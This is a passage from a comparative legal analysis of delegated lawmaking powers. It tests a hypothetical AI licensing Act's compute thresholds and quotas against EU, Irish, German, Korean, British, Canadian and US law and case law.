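### Powers over a single model

The Commission can bring a single model into the systemic-risk class without a delegated act. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability test or of learning that it will. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody notified, it may designate the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. It can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the class, judged by criteria in an annex to the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission could use this power to designate a model like o1-mini, which a compute threshold can miss.

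A provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Parliament and the Council have no right to object to a designation, because it is a decision about one model, not a delegated act. To challenge the designation, the provider has to go to court.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission has a separate power to request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

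The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the Act does not repeat that condition for a recall, which is much harsher. A provider facing a recall would argue that it cannot be "necessary and appropriate" without comparable evidence, and I expect that argument would carry weight.

In *Parliament v Council*, the Court held that the legislature must itself confer serious enforcement powers, and Parliament and the Council did so in Article 93 of the AI Act. But this power is much narrower than Order 5. It concerns models on the market and does not let the Commission stop every large developer from training.

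### The example Act as an EU law

Article 290 allows delegation only to the Commission, and the *Meroni* line of cases separately limits the powers that agencies may receive. If the EU adopted the example Act and made the Commission the regulator, Section 3 would be safe from any objection based on delegation because the legislature fixed the quota itself. Section 4 would fail on its face because it defines no objective or duration.

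The added sentence would supply the objective, and a five-year term like the one in Article 97 would supply the duration. In the United States that would more or less settle the argument over delegation, but in the EU the Court would still have to decide whether what the Commission may change is essential.

Whether changing the threshold is an essential choice may depend on the size of the change. Section 1 forbids training above the threshold without permission, so the figure has a much greater legal effect there than in the AI Act. A modest update that keeps the law aimed at the same sort of model looks non-essential. But Order 2 extends the ban to developers using a tenth of the compute, which involves a choice between safety and the freedom to run a business. The Court could well treat that choice as political.

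Order 5 is a much easier case. Suspending training at every licensed firm for six months requires weighing conflicting interests, and it interferes heavily with the firms' rights. A US regulator relying on the added sentence could try to prove that a quota of zero was necessary. The Commission could prove the same thing and still lose, because only Parliament and the Council could make the decision. They could make it in advance by writing into the Act what kind of emergency justifies a suspension and how long it may last.

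Order 3 fails for a different reason: it cuts one firm's quota, and a delegated act must apply generally. To allow this, the legislature would have to create a separate power to take decisions about individual firms and set criteria for its use, as it did for designating models.

### Ireland: principles and policies

Ireland's Constitution gives its parliament, the Oireachtas, the sole power to make laws for the state. In *Cityview Press* (1980) a company challenged a levy that a state training body charged employers, because the Act had left the body to work out the amount. The Supreme Court held that a delegation is valid if the body only fills in details and gives effect to "principles and policies which are contained in the statute itself". It upheld the levy because the Act had set out the aims of the training scheme and left the body little more than the calculation. In 2025 the US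 Supreme Court took a similar view of the FCC's uncapped charge.

*Maher* (2001) concerned EU milk quotas, which limited how much milk each farmer could sell without paying a levy and were generally tied to the land. In 1999 the EU let member states loosen that tie. The Irish agriculture minister did so by regulation, to the disadvantage of farmers who leased out land together with its quota. They argued that only the Oireachtas could make this choice. The Supreme Court held that the EU regulations already contained the principles and policies, and that the minister had only chosen among the options they left open.

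So an Irish court may find the principles outside the national Act, somewhat as Judge Pan did when she borrowed market shares from an older refrigerant scheme. The regulator acting under section 4 has no such outside source. Under the wording of the *Cityview* test, section 3 should survive and section 4 should fail, which is also the most likely result in the United States.

With the added sentence, most of section 4 would probably pass in Ireland too. I am less sure about Orders 2 and 5. The Irish test permits a regulator to fill in details, and a six-month halt to an industry is hard to describe as a detail. A court that takes the exclusive power of the Oireachtas seriously could also let a regulator supply a number that the Oireachtas left blank but not replace one that it chose, even though the regulator had a clear purpose in both cases.

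### Germany: content, purpose and extent

Under Article 80(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, an Act that authorises regulations must specify the "content, purpose and extent" of the power. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) explained this requirement in a case about beef labels, *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016). The court said that Parliament must not give up its responsibility by delegating power without considering the limits, and that citizens should be able to tell from the Act itself what a regulation might require.

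The Act need not be as exact as possible. German judges may work out the limits from its purpose, context and history, which is roughly what four US justices did in *Gundy*. They expect more precision when a regulation seriously interferes with people's rights, and accept less when the subject is hard to define in advance or when a ministry can update the rules faster than parliament. Both considerations apply to an AI licensing law, since compute figures go out of date quickly but a ban on training without a licence seriously interferes with a business.

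German law adds a doctrine that the legislature must itself take all essential decisions about the exercise of fundamental rights. The effect is similar to that of the EU's rule on essential elements, in that a power can be too important to delegate even if its content, purpose and extent are clear.

Section 4 names what the regulator may change, so it has some content, but it sets no purpose or extent and should fail. The added sentence would supply a purpose and go a fair way towards setting the extent, because "requisite" limits an order in both directions. I think small changes to the threshold or a quota would then be acceptable. Order 5 would still be subject to the doctrine on essential decisions.

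Article 80(1) also allows parliament to give the power to make regulations only to the federal government, a federal minister or the governments of the German states. Parliament therefore cannot give it directly to a specialist regulator, a restriction that a US drafter would not expect. For general changes such as Orders 1, 2 and 5, parliament would have to empower a minister and let the minister pass the power on to the regulator, which German law permits only under certain conditions.

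### When breaking the order is a crime

The beef case concerned a Berlin döner kebab maker whose cold store, on 15 March 2010, held 60 kilograms of unlabelled fresh beef and another 106 kilograms with incomplete labels. A court convicted the manager, who confessed, and fined him 25,000 euros. On appeal the Berlin regional court doubted that the offence was constitutional and referred the question to the BVerfG.

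The German Act made breaches of EU rules on beef labelling punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine, but only if a federal ministry had listed them in a regulation. The only limit on the ministry's power was that the listing had to be "necessary" to enforce the EU rules.

The government argued that the ministry had little discretion, that the penalty was at the lower end, and that people in the meat trade knew which EU regulation the Act meant. The Court struck the offence down. It held that a ministry may flesh out an offence which parliament has created, but may not decide which conduct is criminal. Here the manager could find out what was punishable only by reading the ministry's regulation. The power also broke Article 80(1), because the Act left the ministry entirely free to choose which breaches to punish.

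A criminal penalty raises the standard, and the heavier the penalty, the more precise the Act has to be. People must be able to foresee from the Act what could send them to prison. The Court also regards punishment as one of the most severe ways a state can restrict a person's freedom, so parliament must take responsibility for deciding when to use it.

Suppose the example Act made it a crime to train above the threshold without a licence. A developer using 3 x 10^25 operations would see the Act's threshold of 10^26 and conclude that it needs no licence. Order 2 would then make the same training run a crime. The regulator would reply that parliament created the offence and the order only supplies a number. That argument is reasonable if the Act confines the number to a narrow range. But section 4 as written lets the regulator choose any number, and so decide which training runs are criminal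 without a licence.

US law is much more permissive about this. In *Gundy*, the Supreme Court upheld the delegation even though the case concerned a criminal conviction for failing to register.

Some German lawyers feared that the beef decision would bring down many other offences. Bülte (2016), in *Weitreichende Sanktionslücken im Wirtschaftsstrafrecht durch die Entscheidung des BVerfG*, thought it a mistake to expect no significant effect on the rest of business criminal law. The government later proposed repealing the ministry's list of beef offences (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes und milchrechtlicher Bestimmungen*, 2018). But the Court does not reject every offence that works by reference to other rules, and it upheld one in food law (BVerfG, *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und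 Futtermittelgesetzbuchs*, 2020).

The beef decision also left open whether regulatory fines need a less precise Act than criminal penalties do. The Court saw an argument that they might, because such a fine does not carry the moral blame of a conviction. A German drafter could therefore reserve prison for training above the threshold that parliament itself chose, and attach only regulatory fines to any lower threshold that the regulator sets later.

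### South Korea: a threshold left to a decree

Article 75 of South Korea's Constitution allows the President to issue decrees on matters that an Act has delegated "with the scope specifically defined". The Constitutional Court reads this as a ban on blanket delegation and requires that people be able to predict the decree's broad outline from the Act as a whole. As in Germany, the Court expects more precision where a decree burdens people's rights and less where the subject is technical or changes quickly.

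The limits on delegation are strictest for criminal offences. Parliament may leave elements of an offence to a decree only if there is a pressing need or it cannot realistically settle them in advance. Even then, the Act must let people predict what conduct will be punished and must fix the type and maximum of the penalty.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies this rule. It requires developers to identify and reduce risks across a system's life, and to monitor for safety incidents, if the compute used to train the system reaches a threshold. The Act leaves that threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations.

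A developer challenging the Act would argue that nobody could have predicted the number from reading it, and that a decree could have chosen 10^23 and caught university laboratories. The government could answer that the Act fixes what to measure and what the duties are, that the figure is technical, and that parliament could not sensibly set it years ahead. The penalty also helps the government, because a firm that neglects these duties faces an administrative fine only after ignoring an order to correct the problem, and the maximum is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars. I think the government has the stronger argument, mainly because the duties are fairly light and nobody needs permission to train a model.

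The example Act is harder to defend. Its threshold decides who needs a licence, and a quota can stop a licensed firm from training altogether. Section 3 would survive because it contains its own figure. The Act's starting numbers do not make section 4 safer than the Korean provision, because the regulator can replace them with any others, so they don't help a developer predict the next order. The added sentence would give a developer some basis for predicting it. If breach were a crime, a Korean court would probably want a range as well.

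## Sovereign parliaments and powers to amend Acts by order

The UK Parliament could pass the example Act as it stands, and no court could strike down section 4 for delegating too much. Britain has no written constitution that ranks above Acts of Parliament. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, including one that lets somebody else make laws. A company's challenge to section 4 on this ground would therefore fail in the UK, though it would succeed in Germany and probably in the United States.

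Britain relies on other controls. A House of Lords committee examines the delegated powers in each bill and reports on those it thinks too wide. Parliament can then require a vote on the regulations ministers make under a power. Although the courts cannot quash an Act, they can quash a regulation if the minister went beyond the power, reasoned irrationally or breached the Human Rights Act 1998.

Canada and Australia have written constitutions, but their courts have been almost as permissive. In *Dignan* (1931), Australia's High Court upheld an Act that let the government make dock work regulations that overrode other Acts.

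### Henry VIII powers

A power to amend an Act by regulation or order is called a Henry VIII power, after the king whose Statute of Proclamations of 1539 required people to obey his proclamations as if they were Acts.

Many of these powers are modest. British courts can order premises linked to disorder to close, up to a maximum period set by an Act. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister change that maximum by regulations, after consultation and with Parliament's approval. Another 2026 power lets a minister set the age at which children can agree to online services using their personal data anywhere from 13 to 16, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. Each power covers a single number, and the second also limits the range.

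Section 4 of the example Act gives the regulator a Henry VIII power over the threshold and the quota, because both figures are in the Act. Its power over licence conditions is an ordinary delegated power, because the regulator writes those conditions itself. A British drafter would be surprised that section 4 gives a Henry VIII power to a regulator, since ministers usually hold such powers, and that it requires no parliamentary procedure. Parliament votes on regulations only when the parent Act provides for it, so all five orders would take effect without a vote.

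### Skeleton bills

Lawyers call an Act skeleton legislation if it contains so little policy that ministers decide almost everything later. A recent example is the bill that became the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which covers product safety and weights and measures. The bill had only 14 sections and one schedule (Scottish Parliament, 2024). A former chair of another Lords committee, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), said that with such bills ministers ask Parliament to "allow us to do whatever we eventually decide we would like to do".

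In *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill* (2024), the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee accepted that ministers needed some powers, but thought skeleton legislation was justified only in the most exceptional circumstances, when no other approach would be reasonable. It objected that the bill left ministers to choose the direction of policy, including how closely to follow EU product rules. The bill did not require them to consult anyone, apply criteria or meet any serious precondition before using the powers.

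These objections are close to the ones a US court considers under the intelligible principle test, but the committee can only advise. Ministers told it that product rules must differ between products and change quickly with technology. In the Commons debate, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, answered the committee's criticism by pointing to changes in the number of Henry VIII powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Product Regulation and Metrology Bill [Lords] Debate*. The committee had still objected after looking at the amended bill, but Parliament passed it.

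The example Act fixes a threshold and a quota, so it is not entirely a skeleton. Section 2 is closer to one, because it lets the regulator attach conditions without any indication of what they should achieve. The committee would probably object more strongly to section 4, because it makes even the threshold and quota provisional.

### Canada's carbon price

Canada's Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act of 2018 set up a national carbon price for provinces whose own pricing was too weak. The federal cabinet decided which provinces the scheme covered, and could do so by amending the Act's schedules, which listed the provinces and the charge rates. It could also make regulations that overrode parts of the Act.

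The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act on 25 March 2021, with six of the nine judges in the majority. York University's *The GHG Reference and the Delegation of Legislative Power* (2021) points out that the case was mainly about whether the federal Parliament or the provinces could legislate on carbon pricing. But Chief Justice Wagner, for the majority, also rejected the argument that Parliament had delegated too much. Daly (2021) explains in *The Constitutionality of Henry VIII Clauses in Canada* that the conventional view in Canada is that legislatures may delegate as widely as they like. His later piece, *The Administrative State after the Carbon Tax References*, describes the ruling as the latest in an unbroken line of authority for that view.

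The majority found limits on the cabinet's powers. When choosing provinces, the cabinet had to treat the strictness of their existing emissions pricing as the primary factor. It also had to use all its powers for the Act's purpose of setting a minimum national standard for pricing emissions, and a court could strike down a regulation that pursued some other aim. Because this purpose limited each regulation, the majority did not need a constitutional rule against giving the cabinet these powers.

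Justice Côté dissented in part. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2021), she agreed that carbon pricing could be a matter of national concern and so within the federal Parliament's authority. But she thought the Act as drafted gave the cabinet so much discretion that nothing in it meaningfully limited the executive. She also thought a power to amend an Act by regulation was unconstitutional, because the Constitution Act, 1867 requires the Senate and the House of Commons to take part in changing the law. The majority's answer depends on courts being willing to enforce a statutory purpose, but Côté's concern is that a purpose may be so general that almost any regulation fits it.

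Under the majority's approach, section 4 would be valid in Canada, and a company would have to challenge the five orders individually. The Act's unclear purpose, also a problem in the American analysis, would be of little use to the company against Order 1 or Order 2. Order 5 would be easier to challenge, because an Act that sets up a system for licensing training presumably expects some training to happen, and a zero quota for everyone is hard to reconcile with that.

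### User thresholds under the Online Safety Act

Britain already has a technology law whose thresholds ministers set by regulation. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to protect their users from illegal and harmful content, and it puts the heaviest duties on "Category 1" services. Parliament did not define that category. It left the numbers to the Secretary of State but prescribed how to reach them, as the High Court's *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) sets out:

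1. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had six months to research how user numbers and features such as sharing buttons affect the spread of posts.
2. It then had to advise the minister on suitable thresholds and publish the advice.
3. The minister had to take into account how user numbers and features affect how easily, quickly and widely posts spread.
4. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the draft regulations.

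Ofcom recommended two tests, and the minister adopted both. A service is in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK, about half the population, and uses an algorithm to recommend content. The threshold drops to 7 million, about a tenth of the population, if users can also forward or share posts. Ofcom estimated that between 12 and 16 services would qualify. The regulations came into force on 27 February 2025, 16 months after the Act, so they were no faster than many American rules.

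The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, challenged the regulations together with a volunteer editor. Wikipedia has about 26 million UK users a month. Its tools for volunteers include a feed that sorts new pages for them to check. The regulations defined a recommender system so broadly that this feed might count as one. Wikipedia might then have to let users filter out contributions from people who had not verified their identity, although anonymous volunteers write many of its articles together. Wikimedia feared that it would have to turn away about three-quarters of its British users to stay below the threshold.

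Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the claim in August 2025. He held that the minister did not have to consider every way that each feature might work on each service, because Parliament had asked only for a general assessment of likely effects. He also held that the decision was not irrational, because everyone involved knew that the thresholds would catch some low-risk services and miss some riskier ones, and nobody had put forward a worked-out alternative that did better. He refused to hear the human rights arguments, mainly because Wikimedia had not asked him to decide whether Wikipedia was in Category 1 at all. He warned that his ruling was not a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If Ofcom put Wikipedia in Category 1 and it could not continue to operate, the minister might have to amend the regulations or create an exemption.

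The judgment helps a regulator that wants to set a compute threshold. Training compute is also only a rough measure of what lawmakers care about, and a challenger could easily list harmless models above the threshold and dangerous ones below it, but that would not be enough to win in the High Court. The judge also counted the power to amend the regulations in the minister's favour, because a mistake need not be permanent. A power to vary the threshold can therefore make the original number easier to defend.

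Johnson considered the expert advice and the votes of both Houses when deciding how cautious to be about calling the decision irrational, though he held that neither put it beyond review. An AI regulator using section 4 would have no such advice or votes to rely on. But a company challenging one of its orders could not use one of Wikimedia's main arguments, that the decision-maker had ignored a required factor, because the Act lists none.

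Human rights law gives ministers another reason to be careful with wide powers. A public authority has a defence under the Human Rights Act if an Act of Parliament left it no choice, but a minister who could have picked any number can rarely use it. A court could quash a regulator's order setting an AI training quota at zero. If Parliament set the same quota in an Act, the court could at most declare the Act incompatible with human rights, and the quota would stay in force.

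The statutory procedure also limited what ministers could do. They worried that the thresholds might catch some services by accident, and officials considered several ways to exclude Wikipedia. Ofcom said it would need more research to set more precise thresholds, but had no power to do that research until the first regulations were in force. One minister agreed to the thresholds "reluctantly" because the Act left the government little choice. A drafter who copies this model for AI should give the regulator power to continue its research before the first threshold takes effect.

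### New powers over chatbots

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Online Safety Act does not cover an AI chatbot if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. After people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent, the government promised to close this gap. It did so with a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend an Act by order.

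The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the section lets ministers make regulations that bring AI services under the Act, exempt some kinds of service, and set threshold conditions that determine which providers must comply. Ministers can use this power only to reduce the risk of harm to UK users from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. Any duties they impose must correspond to, or be similar to, duties already in the Act, and both Houses must approve the regulations. Firms that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 per cent of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

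Section 216A is much more limited than section 4. It states what the power is for, and the existing duties give firms some idea of what to expect. These limits might well satisfy an American court too, but they do not determine how many services the regulations will cover, which is the purpose of a threshold.

Critics thought the power was still too wide. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, said its breadth was "not matched by substance", and another peer in the same debate spoke of "Henry VIII powers, to the power of 10" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) includes an estimate by Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, that the proposals then before Parliament amounted to about a third of the Online Safety Act. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex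 University, replied that the new powers were tied to specific harms and were not necessarily a blank cheque.

Woods also complained that the power was too narrow. It had to fit inside a bill about crime, so it covers illegal content but not chatbots that damage people's mental health or encourage addiction. Ministers would need another power or another Act to deal with those harms. An AI licensing Act whose only stated purpose was to prevent deaths and serious injuries would have the same gap if Parliament later became worried about, say, mass unemployment.

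Parliament gave ministers a second power the same day, in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Members of the Lords had wanted an immediate ban on social media for under-16s. The government refused and instead took a broad power to restrict children's access by regulations, with extra procedural safeguards (DLA Piper, 2026). *Online safety etc*, the statutory text, limits the power to protecting children from a risk of harm. Whether to keep children off social media is a hard political question, and an EU court might well treat it as an essential element. The British Parliament could not agree on the answer and was free to leave it to a minister.

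### What Parliament can do after the grant

Most British regulations are statutory instruments, and the parent Act determines how Parliament deals with them.

| Procedure | What must happen | If Parliament does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft affirmative | Both Houses approve a draft before the minister makes it | The regulation never becomes law |
| Made affirmative | The regulation takes effect at once, and both Houses approve it within a set period, often 28 or 40 days | It lapses |
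| Negative | The minister makes the regulation, and either House can vote to annul it, normally within 40 days | It stays in force |

The EU's objection right over a new compute threshold works much like the negative procedure.

The choice of procedure is supposed to reflect the importance of the power. In its memorandum on section 216A, the government says it chose the draft affirmative procedure because the regulations would decide which services come under the Act and what they must do. It defends the negative procedure for a smaller power, which lets ministers list the kinds of online service that must preserve a child's data after the child's death. The list can only include services that the Online Safety Act already regulates. The regulations may also refer to outside research, as updated over time, on which services children use most, so the list could change without new regulations.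 An AI threshold could likewise follow a published index of algorithmic progress, but whoever compiled the index would then have considerable influence over the law.

By this logic Orders 1 and 2 need the affirmative procedure, since they decide who needs a licence.

Neither House can amend a statutory instrument under any of these procedures. Members can only accept or reject it, and they nearly always accept it. Ministers lay very roughly a thousand instruments a year, but the House of Commons has not annulled a negative instrument since 1979, when it rejected an order on paraffin prices. Governments usually have a Commons majority and control most of its timetable, so they can often avoid a vote on a negative instrument. The Lords occasionally resists. In 2015 it declined to approve cuts to tax credits until the government had met certain conditions, and the government dropped the cuts.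 But peers are wary of defeating ministers because they are unelected, and many think they should do so only in exceptional cases.

The count of rejections understates the effect of scrutiny. Ministers sometimes withdraw or rewrite a draft because they expect criticism, and the count leaves out those changes. Scrutiny also depends on good information. The peer who complained about Henry VIII powers in the chatbot debate also said that government departments very often supplied no impact assessment and no useful explanation. That would be a serious problem for a compute threshold, because few members of Parliament could judge for themselves whether 10^25 or 10^27 was sensible.

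A sunset clause makes a power or a regulation expire on a fixed date, whether or not Parliament has noticed a problem. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 let ministers correct laws that would no longer work once Britain left the EU, including by amending Acts. Ministers could not use this power to raise taxes or create serious criminal offences. It expired two years after the transition period ended, and ministers who want it back must ask Parliament.

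In the example Act, a sunset clause on section 4 would constrain the regulator more than a sunset clause on each order. Order 5 already expires after six months, but the regulator can make it again.

### Why a committee of Congress cannot veto an order

American drafters cannot copy the negative procedure by letting either chamber of Congress cancel an order, because the Supreme Court ruled this out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and the immigration authorities suspended his deportation because it would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either chamber overturn a suspension, and the House of Representatives overturned his and five others.

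The Court held that the House had made law by itself. When Congress changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress, both chambers must pass the measure and send it to the President, who can veto it. If a whole chamber cannot act alone, a committee cannot either. The Court then removed the one-chamber veto from the statute but left in place the power to suspend deportations, which Congress had granted on the understanding that it could overrule the result.

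Justice White's dissent remains the best argument for the legislative veto. He wrote that Congress had put one in nearly 200 statutes, and that without it Congress must either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over power and lose control of how officials use it. The majority did not deny that the veto was convenient, but it thought the framers had deliberately made lawmaking cumbersome.

Congress has continued to write committee vetoes, and a recent AI proposal contains one. Moolenaar's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed in the House of Representatives in June, would have the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence create metrics for AI hardware in China, Russia and other "countries of concern". The metrics, such as chips' processing power and memory bandwidth, would be used in an annual assessment. They are not licensing thresholds, and the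 amendment specifically denies the Secretary any new authority to tighten or relax export controls.

Two years after the first assessment, the Secretary could add, change or remove metrics after giving four congressional committees 90 days' notice. A written objection from either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee would block a change or removal, but not an addition.

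The Secretary's best defence probably fails. It is that these metrics bind no company and determine only what goes into a report, and that Congress can ask for the information it wants. But *Chadha* treated executive officials as people outside Congress whose legal powers a single chamber cannot alter, and the objection would stop the Secretary from using a power that the statute grants. The notice requirement is valid, because a delay gives Congress time to pass a law if it dislikes the change.

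The objection clause may never be tested. No company loses anything when a metric for measuring Chinese chips changes, so it is hard to see who would have standing to sue. The Secretary might also prefer to stay on good terms with the committees, whatever the law permits. If the same clause applied to Order 2, a newly covered developer would have good reason to sue.

The safest of Congress's lawful alternatives is the joint resolution of approval in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because both chambers pass it and it goes to the President. Congress can also overturn a new rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. But a President will rarely sign a resolution overturning his own administration's rule, so this mostly works against rules left by a predecessor. A threshold that takes effect unless Congress objects is therefore much harder for Congress to stop than one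 that needs its approval.

### Whether scrutiny can replace limits

The case for wide powers under close scrutiny is that nobody knows enough to write the details into an Act. The UK government made this argument for section 216A. It had not finished consulting, lacked evidence on which duties would work, and did not want to wait for another suitable bill. With AI, delay could be harmful because compute thresholds go out of date quickly. Regulations are also easier to correct, as Johnson noted in Wikimedia's case. Unlike most American regulators, a British minister sits in Parliament and has to answer there for a bad threshold.

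Opponents argue that scrutiny after a power is granted is too weak to make up for missing limits. A yes-or-no vote forces members to accept a flawed threshold or have none at all. The power also passes to the next government, whose aims may be different. Several of Yan's interviewees feared that technology firms would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of members, and that rules made by a short cut would be easier to attack in court. The Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, agrees that members have little influence over policy once they have granted a broad power. It wants major decisions made by statutory instrument to be scrutinised in proportion to their importance, while ministers can still act fast.

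The critics are right that ministers have little reason to fear annulment, since the Commons has not annulled a negative instrument in over 45 years. The defenders are right that speed matters, but most changes to a compute threshold are foreseeable and do not need an unlimited power. Parliament could let ministers move the figure within a range by the negative procedure and require an affirmative vote to go outside it. Only Order 5 might be urgent. Under the made affirmative procedure, a minister could halt training the day after a serious accident, and the halt would end within weeks unless both Houses voted to keep it.

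## How far a power to vary reaches

Even if section 4 survives every constitutional challenge, a company can argue that a particular order does more than "vary" something. This argument concerns only the meaning of the Act, so it is available in Britain and Canada as well as in countries where courts strike down statutes. Judges in Britain and the United States have read verbs like "vary" more narrowly than the officials who relied on them.

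### Price lists and the word "modify"

A section of the US Communications Act of 1934 makes telephone companies file their prices with the FCC and charge only those prices. It also lets the FCC "modify any requirement" in the section. AT&T had a virtual monopoly in 1934, but by 1979 it faced real competition for long-distance calls. The FCC came to think that filing burdened newcomers and helped companies match one another's prices, so it made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T. AT&T wanted its rivals to file too, and in *MCI v. AT&T* (1994) the U.S. Supreme Court sided with AT&T by five votes to three.

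Justice Scalia, for the majority, started with dictionaries, nearly all of which defined "modify" as making a moderate or minor change. The FCC's side had found one that included "basic or important" changes. Scalia thought that dictionary was wrong, because a word covering both small and fundamental changes would just mean "change". He joked that only a speaker who was being sarcastic, or deliberately understating things, would use "modified" for what the French Revolution did to the nobles.

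Scalia then asked how much the change mattered to the rest of the Act. Customers could recover overcharges only by comparing their bills with the filed price, and competitors needed filed prices to prove discrimination. He therefore called abolishing the filing duty for companies that served 40 per cent of long-distance customers a "fundamental revision". He had some sympathy for the FCC's economics, but replied that "it was not the idea Congress enacted into law in 1934".

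The word "any" let the FCC modify every requirement in the section, but how far it could change each one still depended on the verb "modify". The AI regulator would have the same difficulty with "any threshold, condition or quota". "Vary" may be a little looser than "modify", because people say that prices vary wildly, but a court that wanted to limit the power could easily do so by reading "vary" in its ordinary sense of a partial change.

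The regulator could point out that Section 4 lacks two limits found in the 1934 Act. That Act let the FCC make general modifications only for "special circumstances or conditions", and it specifically barred the agency from lengthening a notice period beyond 120 days. Scalia found it hard to believe that Congress had bothered to forbid longer notice periods while leaving the FCC free to abolish filing altogether.

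### Legal aid and the word "vary"

British ministers often hold powers to "vary" parts of an Act. One Act lists the kinds of civil case in which people in England and Wales can get publicly funded legal help, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible, may by order add services to the list or "vary or omit" them. In 2013 the minister decided to refuse most civil legal aid to people who were not lawfully resident, or who had never lived lawfully in the country for 12 months.

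In *R (on the application of The Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016), all seven UK Supreme Court judges held that the Lord Chancellor had no power to introduce a residence test for civil legal aid by order. Lord Neuberger accepted that the wording of the power could "just about" stretch to cover the test. But its natural meaning concerned services, and the test excluded people for a reason unrelated to the services they needed. Another section of the same Act set out which individuals qualified, and the Lord Chancellor conceded that he could not have made the order under that section either.

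Neuberger also explained how British courts read Henry VIII powers, which let ministers change Acts by regulation. Such powers are exceptional because Parliament scrutinises regulations much less than bills, so courts resolve real doubt about them against the minister. He quoted a textbook's warning that the more general the words of a power, the more likely it is that some use within their literal meaning goes beyond what Parliament had in mind. A drafter who writes "any" to give the regulator the widest possible power may thus encourage a judge to look for limits. But where the words leave little room for doubt, Neuberger said, a court must not cut them down by an artificial reading.

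The minister argued that his order served the Act's purpose because both aimed to save money and direct legal aid to the people who most deserved it. Neuberger thought this described the purpose far too generally. An AI regulator that defended every order as promoting "AI safety" would probably face the same objection.

### A power to define "serious"

A closer British parallel to Order 2 is the Court of Appeal's decision in *The National Council for Civil Liberties* (2025), a case brought by the campaign group known as Liberty. Under the Public Order Act 1986, the police can impose conditions on a march or assembly that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly or recklessly breaks the conditions commits a crime. In 2022 Parliament let the Home Secretary make regulations about the meaning of that phrase, including by defining any aspect of it.

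In 2023 the Home Secretary used the power to provide that serious disruption included hindrance or delay that was "more than minor". The House of Lords had already rejected much the same change when the government proposed it as an amendment to a bill. Both Houses then approved the regulations.

The government argued that the Home Secretary could choose any definition the language could bear. Lord Justice Underhill answered that "serious" could not bear this one, because "minor" marks a low threshold and "serious" a high one, and the two do not meet. He added that he would have rejected the government's case even if they did, for reasons of context:

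- Parliament was unlikely to let a minister alter a test on which the whole balance between protesters and everyone else depended.
- The test affected fundamental rights, and breaking a condition was a criminal offence.
- A Henry VIII power calls for the narrower reading if there are two.

The government also relied on another 2023 Act, in which Parliament itself had treated some more-than-minor disruption as serious. Underhill rejected this argument. Parliament can give a word an odd meaning in its own Act, but that does not suggest it let a minister do the same.

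The regulations failed despite the affirmative votes, because in Britain a vote to approve regulations cannot enlarge the power that Parliament gave in the Act. A regulator's new AI threshold could therefore still be challenged after passing both Houses.

### Major questions

The major questions doctrine gives American judges an extra reason to read an agency's power narrowly. It requires the agency to point to clear authority from Congress before making a decision of vast economic or political significance.

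*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first majority opinion to use the doctrine's name. The Clean Air Act let the EPA limit emissions from power plants by reference to the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually based these limits on equipment a plant could install. In the Clean Power Plan of 2015, it instead treated a grid-wide shift from coal to gas and renewable power as the best system. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress had not given the agency that power.

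Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the EPA's reading was plausible as a matter of language, but he required "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" in extraordinary cases (reproduced in Barnett and Blackman 2022, *Constitutional Law*). Drawing on the telephone case, he added that Congress does not usually use oblique language to let an agency make a "radical or fundamental change" to a statutory scheme (quoted by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general). It also counted against the EPA that it had found a new and transformative power in a decades-old law.

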